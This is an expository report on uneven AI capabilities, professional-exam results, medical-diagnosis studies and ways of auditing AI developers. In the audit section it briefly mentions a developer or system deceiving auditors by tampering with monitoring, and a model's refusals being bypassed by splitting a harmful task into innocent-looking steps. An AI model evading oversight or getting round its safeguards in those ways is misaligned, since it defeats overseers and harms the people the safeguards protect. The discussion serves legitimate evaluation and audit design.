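### When a model gets the same question right only sometimes

A score from one attempt at each question does not distinguish a task that the model can't do from one that it usually does correctly. Kelly and colleagues therefore put every question to each model six times. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure, because one wrong answer in sixteen attempts fails the group. Averaged over all the models, about half of the failures on this measure came from questions that the model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

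When Gemini 4 Carbon failed a question, that was only a weak sign that it would fail a near copy. The model answered 93.8 per cent of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on related questions had been independent, it would have got all four questions in a group right 77.4 per cent of the time (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5 per cent, so its failures clustered slightly. They would tend to cluster more if a wrong answer meant that the model lacked the ability in question. An examiner who finds a failure therefore can't map the extent of the weakness by asking a few more questions of the same kind.

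Different models often fail the same question. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models made mistakes, a single question accounted for at least half of the wrong attempts. So a second model is a less independent check on the first than an overseer might hope.

About 40 per cent of the models' mistakes were small, in that the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Some wrong answers repeated a familiar solution that no longer applied, as when a model gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the examiners had changed its key condition. This kind of error is a problem in professional work, where an unusual case may differ from a common one in only one detail.

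A model's relative strengths can also change with its settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its score on visual tasks fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. The model's weaker area therefore shifted from visual tasks to mathematical and rule-following ones.

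### Predicting success from what a task demands

An examiner who has only a list of scores on individual tasks cannot say anything about a task that is not on the list. Zhou and colleagues try to solve this by describing tasks and models on the same scales. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven concern general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, five concern fields of knowledge, and two concern how unusual and how long a task is. Each rubric grades a question from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model applies the rubrics, after checks that its grades agree well with those of human raters.

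The researchers graded 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks by how much each demands in areas such as logical reasoning and medical knowledge, then gave them to 15 models. They defined a model's ability in each area as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and 4 in medical knowledge will probably fail a question that demands 4 in reasoning, however little medicine the question requires. The gap between the model's reasoning ability and the question's demand also suggests why it fails.

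The grading showed that many benchmarks measure abilities besides the ones they are meant to test. For example, a civil service examination that researchers use to test logical reasoning also depends substantially on several other abilities. This may partly explain why benchmark scores correlate so strongly, since tests with different names can require the same mixture of abilities.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to forecast whether a model would answer a given question correctly, using the demand levels and a measure of how easy the question is to guess. Given a random pair of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a better chance about 84 per cent of the time when it had trained on questions from the same tasks. The figure was 81 per cent for tasks that were not in its training data, and 75 per cent when whole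 benchmarks were left out. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and so would a forecast based only on the model's average score, because that forecast would be the same for every question.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version the researchers later published in *Nature*, reports about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. In the earlier paper, 0.88 and 0.87 are these two models' scores on the pairwise measure just described, which isn't the same as the share of forecasts that come true. If 88 per cent does refer to that share, the improvement over guessing is smaller than it sounds, because always predicting that GPT-4o would succeed would have been right for the 71 per cent of questions it answered correctly.

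The lowest figure is probably the most relevant to licensing, since professional work is likely to differ from existing benchmarks at least as much as the benchmarks differ from one another. The drop on unfamiliar benchmarks was also largest for models that reason at length before answering, as the leading models now do. But the forecasts remained well calibrated. When the program gave a set of questions from an unfamiliar benchmark a 70 per cent chance of being answered correctly, the true rate was typically within about four percentage points of that. Such a tool could help an overseer estimate how often a model will fail at a new kind of work, even if the tool often misjudges which cases the model will get wrong.

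Even with better data, the method would have two limits. An ability of 4 means that the model fails half the tasks at level 4, and a licence would normally require a much higher success rate. The near copies in Humanity's First Exam are designed to make the same demands, so a forecast from demand levels would be about the same for all of them, although a model may answer three perfectly and fail the fourth. Microsoft says the method could be extended to pictures and physical tasks, so it does not yet cover the visual mistakes that make up about three quarters of the wrong answers on that exam.

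### Will the unevenness last?

Toner argued in October 2025 that the unevenness may well continue, partly because of how developers improve models. They let models practise on tasks where a computer can check the result, so progress is fast in mathematics and coding. It's harder to set up practice for business strategy, where nobody knows for years whether a decision was right, or for planning children's summer holidays around several camps and their friends' plans. If models' abilities did soon even out, a regulator could wait and then examine them like people.

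Another reason is that models need information about the setting they work in. A programmer can give a model an entire code base as text, but much of what an office worker knows has never been written down. A system exposed to customers, hackers or an enemy army also has to cope with people who are trying to make it fail, while a scientist's assistant only has to be helpful. Finally, AI is less capable at physical work than at mental work, and Toner thinks the boundary between them is less clear than it looks. For example, an experienced chemist can advise a colleague by video call, but the advice draws on decades of handling equipment.

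None of these reasons implies that any particular task will remain impossible for AI. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and her argument is about the order and timing of those advances. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in which training on a narrow objective leaves other abilities underdeveloped, but they do not test it on real systems.

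The main argument that unevenness will not last is that once AI can do AI research, it can find and fix its own weak areas. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to persist, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses left. Toner also grants that people who expect this may be right. The difficulties she describes would still slow such a system down, since it too would need some way to tell whether a business strategy had worked.

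Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that people will permanently outperform AI at any kind of task. Although a common explanation of unevenness is that evolution equipped people for certain tasks and not for others, AI has steadily caught up on skills that evolution rewarded, including recognising faces, producing language and working out what others are thinking. Coey nevertheless believes that the gap between models' best and worst performance is growing, because their best performance keeps improving and every model so far still makes some basic mistakes.

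These two views are compatible, because a model can outperform people at everything and still be uneven. It might be slightly better than people at reading charts and vastly better at algebra. Its jaggedness index would be high, but a clinic worried about weak spots would have little reason for concern. A model's lowest relevant score could become good enough for a job long before its scores even out. Coey adds that by the time a very uneven system's worst performance matches people's, its average will be far above theirs.

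Recent releases show that low scores can rise quickly. On the visual questions of Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5 per cent on the strict measure and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 90.2 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's profile is fairly even, with scores between 88.9 and 98.3 per cent in the four broad categories of question.

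But these questions target the weaknesses of models from the middle of 2026, and 16 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested came out after they had finished collecting the questions. A newer model may have overcome those weaknesses but have others that the exam does not cover. To find out whether unevenness is shrinking, researchers would have to choose tasks without regard to what models get wrong, then test models on those same tasks over several years. Epoch AI suggests a related test, in which researchers find a benchmark for something unusual that developers have not trained for and see whether good models do well on it anyway. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the developers trained on, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to get more attention than the rest.

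## What does it show when an AI system passes a professional examination?

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar examination with a score in about the top 10 per cent of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to trace its source. OpenAI's technical report cited none. A draft paper by the people who ran the simulation cited an online percentile chart in a footnote. The body that writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, doesn't publish percentiles. Illinois used to publish them for its own similar exam, and its chart for February 2019 put a score of 300, two points above GPT-4's 298, at the 90th percentile.

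GPT-4's bar exam score looks better when it is compared with the scores of February candidates. Of the 710 people who took the Illinois exam in February 2021, 426 were repeating it, and repeaters score well below first-time candidates. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written half |
|---|---|---|
| All July candidates | 68th | 48th |
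| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, which assume that scores follow a bell curve.

Martínez's re-analysis corrects GPT-4's ranking but does not overturn its pass, because a state bar considers only whether a candidate reached the pass mark. Most states using the exam set that mark between 260 and 270 out of 400. Martínez also doubts that the graders marked GPT-4's written answers properly, but the model scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half, so it would have reached 270 with only 112 on the written half, far below the average.

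On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored about 14 points above the average first-time candidate on multiple choice and about 4 points below on the written answers. It passed on the combined score, where the stronger half made up for the weaker one. Martínez points out that multiple-choice questions don't resemble a lawyer's work. The model had also been trained on a vast amount of text, so the closed-book exam was in effect open-book for it.

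### Familiar questions and altered answers

Exam questions can end up in a model's training data, as Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from a group led by Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. The model may then do well on those questions and badly on new ones.

Researchers can check whether a model benefited from seeing exam questions in training by comparing its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 79.8 per cent of the earlier cases and 73.5 per cent of the later ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but the percentages imply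 that only about 34 cases were later ones, too few to rule out a fall of 20 percentage points. The model is less likely to have seen six other cases in the study, because their owners have never released them.

A model can also depend on a question's familiar form without having memorised the question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical examination questions, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

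| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues argue that the models were partly matching patterns, because a model that reasoned its way to the answer would have kept its score when the medicine had not changed. The test doesn't quite establish this. The altered questions are probably harder for people too, since a candidate has to reject every listed treatment or diagnosis and has no correct one to recognise. No doctors took the altered questions, so nobody knows how many marks they would have lost.

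DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same score on the original questions but were 25 percentage points apart on the altered ones. Whatever the cause, the original examination had not distinguished two models that differed a great deal.

### Mistakes that human candidates rarely make

GPT-4 reached a passing score on Japan's national medical licensing examination, but Sun and colleagues report that language models sometimes chose options on the exam that a doctor must never choose. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How psychometrics can enhance AI healthcare evaluation* (2025) gives the example of euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

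The Japanese examiners count choices such as recommending euthanasia separately, and a candidate who makes more than a few fails whatever the total score. AI developers usually report only the percentage of correct answers, so recommending euthanasia lowers a system's reported score no more than choosing the second-best antibiotic.

Examinations have no penalty for some other errors because examiners never needed one. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* gave three chatbots 200 German multiple-choice questions in medicine. They answered between 93 and 96 per cent correctly, on a test where students averaged 35 per cent, yet all three occasionally gave an answer that was not among the options. This is harmless in a test, but hospital ordering software that sometimes returned a drug or dose outside the permitted list would need a separate check, and the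 examination score does not show that need.

### Skills that the examination leaves out

The written part of a licensing examination for doctors doesn't have to test whether candidates notice that a patient has left something out, because medical schools teach this skill and supervisors watch for it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much leaving this skill untested can matter with AI.

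Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to seek treatment, and four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. Given the full scenarios, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to consult one of the models or to use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The odds of naming one were about 1.8 times as high in the group without the models.

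Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, and users often left it out of their final answer. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a bleed on the brain, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

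Bean and colleagues also tested whether examination questions could have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions on the same medical conditions and compared each model's score with how well people did when using it. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also replaced the volunteers with a second AI acting as the patient, but the models did better with these simulated patients, and the results only weakly matched those with real people.

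The participants were acting out a written scenario, and no doctor interviewed them for comparison. Still, the study is close to a direct test of extrapolation, the step in Kane's argument from examination tasks to real ones, and that step failed for these three models.

Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, note that advanced models have scored far above the human average on the exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which is for investment professionals. They warn that correct answers don't show that a model has the abilities of the people who usually give them, because people take such exams in the course of long training. Even people who pass the exams must also have about 4,000 hours of relevant work experience before the institute that runs them awards the qualification.

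### The Cambridge group's argument and its replacement tests

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of its researchers' position, a doctor who does well in an examination will probably do well at many medical tasks outside it, but an AI system with the same score may make mistakes that such a doctor never would.

The claim about doctors is too generous, because Canadian doctors' written and clinical scores correlated only weakly. The claim about AI applies when models are compared with people, but not when they are compared with each other, because models' scores on different tests do correlate. The journal article by Sun and colleagues is more cautious than the summary. It calls the assumption that a score on a limited set of tasks represents performance on all the others "unsubstantiated", not false.

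The group would keep examinations but add tests of constructs, the psychologists' term for underlying abilities or traits that explain a cluster of related behaviours. Researchers can identify constructs through factor analysis of models' scores, or experts can name them from their knowledge of good practice. Google's research system AMIE has already been tested on constructs of the second kind. Actors played patients, and specialists rated how AMIE conducted the consultations, partly against the criteria of the British clinical examination for new doctors.

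To test empathy, the group suggests having a chatbot talk to an actor who has just received tragic news. A joke might be a kind response to a friend's bad day but a terrible one to tragic news. Such a conversation has no answer key that could leak into the training data. But raters may disagree about how well the chatbot responded, and the group would have examiners report how much they disagree.

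Sun and colleagues hope that scores on constructs will predict performance on untested tasks. The case for this is less certain than the case for practical tests. Their main example is the three-factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues, but most later studies found one dominant factor, which is little help in finding where a particular model is weak. Sun and colleagues also caution that constructs developed for people may not fit AI. A practical test avoids some of this difficulty because it samples the work itself, but examiners would need many consultations for each kind of patient, just as they do with doctors.

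### Twenty-one models and twenty-nine patients

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case proceeded in stages, from the list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) through the choice of tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students marked more than 16,000 answers. A model got full credit only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one.

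Models did much worse at the start of a case than at the end. According to the study's abstract, quoted by Science-Based Medicine, every model failed more than 80 per cent of the time to give a fully correct differential diagnosis, while failure rates for the final diagnosis ranged from 9 to 39 per cent. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, when a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

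The marking probably accounts for part of the gap. The medical site Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at about 75 per cent when partly correct answers count. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly three times in four, with independent mistakes, it will get all six right only 18 per cent of the time (0.75⁶) and fail the other 82 per cent. A final diagnosis is usually a single item, so it offers fewer chances for error. The study had no human comparison, and doctors might also have failed many of the longer lists.

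To penalise uneven performance, Rao and colleagues devised a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, treatment and other questions) along five spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area that a perfect model would cover. If the accuracies in order round the wheel are r₁ to r₅, the score is:

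(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5

Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and the new score from 0.64 to 0.78. Rao and colleagues present this as evidence that accuracy hides important differences, but most of the extra spread comes from squaring. A model with perfectly even performance has a new score equal to the square of its accuracy, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The models also rank almost identically on the two measures, with a correlation of 0.98.

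The overall score also doesn't always penalise unevenness. A model with 0.8 in every area gets an overall score of 0.64. A model with 1.0 in three neighbouring areas and 0.5 in the other two has the same average but scores 0.65. If the areas are rearranged on the wheel so that the two weak ones are no longer next to each other, the same model scores 0.60. A regulator worried about weak spots would do better to set a minimum for each area.

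### When AI outperforms doctors

The strongest evidence against dismissing examination results comes from tests that are much closer to medical practice. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors the records of 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department, and asked for likely diagnoses at three points in each case. Two other doctors graded the answers without being told which were the model's, and could rarely tell.

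At the first assessment, when least is known about the patient, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for the two doctors. By the time of admission, it was right in 82 per cent of cases, compared with 79 and 70 per cent for the doctors. The cases came from unpolished hospital records, so it is hard to attribute the result to leaked questions or tidy textbook cases.

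Microsoft reported a wider gap in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs a simulated panel of experts on top of a language model. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in. This process is much closer to what Rao and colleagues found lacking. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a Doctor") that the system was 83 per cent accurate on 304 very difficult published cases, compared with 36 per cent for general physicians using textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent for those without them. On emergency admissions, the system was 80 per cent accurate and doctors 47 per cent.

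Hospitals would normally send the difficult cases to specialists or a team, but neither took part in the simulation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, have begun a study with real patients.

These results are strong evidence that models which pass medical examinations have learned more than how to pass examinations. They also show that doctors perform less well than a patient might hope. A regulator who refused a system because of its occasional strange mistakes would have to weigh those mistakes against the diagnoses that doctors miss.

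An average advantage doesn't show which patients are affected by the remaining mistakes, though. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse where o1 failed, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English. The model missed about 25 diagnoses at the first assessment, too few to show in detail where it is weak. The doctors and the model also worked only from text, and neither had to examine a patient, read a scan or decide whom to treat first.

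### Which failures have newer models overcome?

Newer models no longer show some of the early failures. On five cases about how to treat a patient, GPT-4 had a median score of 42 per cent, only slightly above the 34 per cent scored by doctors using ordinary references, while o1-preview scored 89 per cent. On 70 of the journal's diagnostic puzzles, Brodeur and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 73 per cent of cases and o1-preview in 89 per cent. O1-preview dates from 2024, and the leading models are now several generations ahead of it.

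Models have made only partial progress on the altered answers. In that study, the two models trained to reason at length lost 9 and 16 percentage points, while the other four lost between 26 and 38. Today's leading models all reason in this way, so they would probably lose less than GPT-4o did. But Kelly and colleagues still found current models giving the textbook answer to riddles whose key condition had changed, so the fault has not disappeared.

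Brodeur and colleagues found no clear improvement in identifying diagnoses so dangerous that a doctor must consider them even when they are unlikely, an ability that matters a great deal for safety. O1-preview typically listed 92 per cent of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. The comparison included only 18 answers from the model, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

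Newer models also still perform unevenly across closely related kinds of work. In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh gave GPT-5 practice questions for three professions that often treat the same patients. It answered 91 per cent correctly in physical therapy, 83 per cent in speech therapy and 79 per cent in occupational therapy, though the questions may not have been equally hard. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports uneven performance within a single examination on prenatal diagnosis. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on questions that required matching items from two lists, but on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 points lower than a chief physician.

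The three models that Bean and colleagues tested date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking a worried person at home the right questions. Their examination scores won't show whether they are, because the older models usually reached the pass mark too.

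## What can an audit of a general-purpose AI system establish?

Besides seeing an AI system's answers, an auditor can read the company's internal records, interview staff and check how the company supervises its own work. An audit may therefore reveal things about the system that no examination score shows. Auditors of accounts and products have long used this kind of evidence because they can't inspect every item either.

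### From a sample to an opinion

Suppose a company made 200,000 payments last year. Its auditor will probably check the largest ones individually, because a single error in one of these could distort the accounts. For the rest, the auditor traces a random sample back to invoices and bank records and tests the company's internal controls, such as payment software that blocks each payment until a second employee approves the invoice. If the auditor checks a few dozen payments spread across the year and finds that every one was approved this way, and nobody could switch the rule off, the unchecked payments were probably approved too.

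Evidence from controls, unlike evidence from a random sample, depends on the assumption that the untested payments went through the same procedure as the tested ones. An auditor who discovers that one subsidiary uses different software has to test that subsidiary separately.

A laboratory that certifies kettles assumes that the few it tests represent the rest. It boils, drops and short-circuits them, and inspectors visit the factory to check that the parts and the assembly line haven't changed. The results apply to a customer's kettle only if the factory made it in the same way. Applying results from one copy to another is easy for software, because every copy of a model is identical. But a general-purpose model has thousands of jobs, whereas a kettle has only one, which the laboratory can test directly. Any job the model does badly, every copy will also do badly.

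### How many tests would it take?

The arithmetic for a sample of invoices with no errors also applies to an AI system's performance on a single type of task. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 randomly drawn tests can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049). The tests must be drawn from the cases the system will handle in use, and someone must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

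Suppose a clinic wants to use the system for fifty types of task, and the auditor can infer nothing about one type from success at another. Each type then needs its own 300 tests, or 15,000 in total. Spreading 300 tests over the fifty types would leave only six for each. If the system failed a quarter of the time at one type, it would still have an 18 per cent chance of passing all six tests (0.75⁶).

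Even 15,000 tests are too few to support all fifty conclusions at once, because the 95 per cent confidence applies to each type separately. If the system is poor, an auditor who reaches fifty such conclusions should expect some of them to be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all fifty together, the auditor would need nearly 700 tests of each type, or about 34,000 in total. A rule that allows no failures would also reject very good systems. A system that failed once in a thousand attempts at every type would have about three chances in ten million of passing all 15,000 tests. Allowing one failure per type raises the number of tests needed for each type from 300 to 473.

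Whether this many tests is practical depends mostly on how the answers are marked. A computer can mark 15,000 coding problems overnight, but if a doctor needs ten minutes to judge each answer, marking 15,000 takes 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The results apply only to the version tested. After a material change, the auditor has to start again, preferably with new questions in case the old ones are now in the training data. Four such changes in a year would require 60,000 more tests.

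An audit would need fewer tests if failure rates were correlated across tasks. If the system failed equally often at all fifty types, auditors could estimate that rate by testing any of them.

| How the fifty types are related | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 15,000 |
| Ten families, with a single failure rate in each | 3,000 |
| A single failure rate throughout | 300 |

The auditor would have to know the task families beforehand, though, and tasks that look alike may not belong together. Kelly and colleagues found models that answered three of four near-identical questions perfectly and failed the fourth. Ratings of what each task demands, like those of Zhou and colleagues, might be a better basis for grouping tasks than an auditor's intuition.

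Partial correlation helps an auditor less than the table might suggest. Suppose the auditor has results for many earlier models on two types of task, and the two sets of results correlate at 0.73, the median correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks. Knowing a new model's result on one type then narrows the likely range of its result on the other by about a third, since √(1 − 0.73²) is 0.68. This could help the auditor decide where to test most heavily, but the prediction is too imprecise to show that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

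### Weak spots that the user cannot see

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a user who knows how good an AI system is on average but not how reliable it is on the task at hand. The model is economic theory and uses no data from real systems, but it shows how an average can mislead that user.

Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line as a random walk, so answers to neighbouring tasks are usually close, and answers to distant ones can differ a great deal. The AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points, on average λ of them per unit of length. Between two known points it makes the best estimate it can, which lies on the straight line joining the two known answers. If a task is at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the known point on the other, the expected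 squared error is

*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest midway between known points, but the user can't see where those points are.

Gans explains the main result by imagining a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. A walker who needs that average to be below 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though an engineer who averages the spans would approve it.

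Users of an AI system are more likely to encounter long gaps because long gaps contain more tasks. If points are scattered randomly with density λ, the average gap has length 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of length 2/λ. The average squared error within a gap is one-sixth of its length, so users experience an average squared error of 1/(3λ). A benchmark that takes one task from each gap reports half that, 1/(6λ). A user who must decide in advance whether to rely on the system for everything should do so only if they can tolerate a squared error of at least 1/(3λ), so some users who trusted the benchmark would rely on the system too early.

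Making the system better doesn't correct the benchmark. If the AI learns twice as many points, its average error halves, but so does the error that the benchmark reports. The ratio between the two depends on how irregular the gaps are. In general, users experience an error of

(1 + *CV*²) / (6λ)

where *CV* is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. It is 1 for randomly scattered points. If the points were evenly spaced it would be 0, and the benchmark would be right. A developer gains most for users by adding a known point in the middle of the longest gap, since the improvement grows with the square of the gap's length. The benchmark rewards a new point equally wherever it goes, so a developer who wants a good score has no reason to look for the worst weakness.

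The exact factor of two comes from assuming random scatter, and nobody has measured the gaps in a real model. Gans's landscape may also understate failures, because tasks very close to a known point are always safe there, whereas real models sometimes fail a near copy of a question they can answer. Even so, taking the same number of tests from each topic on a syllabus may make a system look more reliable than sampling from records of what users ask would. Sampling from records avoids the bias Gans describes, although it covers only present uses.

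Users would do much better if they could see how reliable the system was at each task. They could then benefit even from a system too unreliable for general use, by using it only for the tasks it does reliably. Learning which tasks those are from experience can be slow. Gans derives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of well-chosen tests. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies across tasks, halving that limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in only one respect, and about 20 times as many if they differ in ten. An organisation can therefore find out fairly quickly where a system is reliable within a narrow, standardised job, but would struggle to do so for open-ended work.

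Users who have learned to avoid some kind of task also won't notice when an update makes the system good at it. Gans assumes here that updates never make anything worse, which no auditor could take for granted.

### Auditing the developer

An auditor who cannot test every task could examine the organisation that builds and tests the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) for developers whose systems are at most about a year behind the best. Outside experts with access to confidential information would check whether the developer's safety and security claims are true, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry good practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

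The proposal covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might approve the public chatbot while staff use an internal model with far wider permissions, or the developer might relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still carry them out when a larger program splits the work into innocent-looking steps. Good security around the public product is of little use if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server.

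An auditor's confidence depends on time and access, so the proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a finding | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents |
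| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, company records, staff interviews | The developer's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The developer ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
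| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all such developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 immediately achievable, and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits, but they are open about the limits of each level.

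At level 2, the auditor assumes that the sampled parts of the company are representative of the rest. Level 3 relies less on this assumption because the auditor accounts for all the developer's computing power, much as a financial auditor checks that a ledger is complete before sampling from it. Because systems change often, each finding would also list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse automatically if any of those conditions stopped being met. Automatic monitoring would track settings that change daily, while auditors might return once or twice a year to examine things that change more slowly, such as the safety culture.

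None of this certifies that a model is competent at a task. In the accounting example, the control applies to every payment, so evidence that it works also covers payments that nobody checked. A developer's release procedure applies to each new version of a model, not to each answer the model gives. An auditor can confirm that the developer tested the model on referral letters, took the results seriously and reported them honestly. How well those tests predict the model's error rate at a particular clinic depends on their quality and on how closely the test letters resembled the clinic's.

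Brundage and colleagues count unreliable performance among the risks to examine, and a well-run developer probably finds more of its models' weak spots than a careless one. But a careful developer may also release a very uneven model and report candidly where it fails. Some controls act on each answer, such as a program that blocks any drug dose outside a permitted range. An auditor can test these controls in much the same way as the rule about approving invoices, and the conclusion will extend to untested prescriptions.

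### Standards, updates and independence

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that regulators could make broad AI licensing or auditing work. One reason is that tests before release are most useful when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common accidents. Developers build general-purpose models without a particular task in mind, so nobody can list the situations a test should imitate. This objection is strong against a single licence for a model, but weaker against an audit of a particular deployment. Guha and colleagues themselves think a separate system with one purpose, such as a tool for credit decisions, may suit auditing well.

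An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. In American accounting, companies follow one set of rules for reporting items such as revenue, and auditors follow another for verifying the reports. Audits date back to the mid-nineteenth century, but regulators imposed common rules only after the 1929 stock market crash. AI has few comparable rules, and terms such as "fair" have several statistical definitions that a system often can't satisfy at once. New York City required employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, but it had to delay enforcement twice while it worked out what the auditors should measure.

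Technical standards take a long time to agree on. The US government began research on automatic fingerprint matching in 1967, and a standard that let different live scanners work together followed in 1993. An AI standard that took half as long would be obsolete on publication. Guha and colleagues mention a quicker alternative from computer security, a certification called SOC 2, which checks whether a company has and follows its own internal controls. SOC 2 adapts easily to new technology, but like any audit that mainly compares a developer with its own policies, its value depends on how demanding those policies are.

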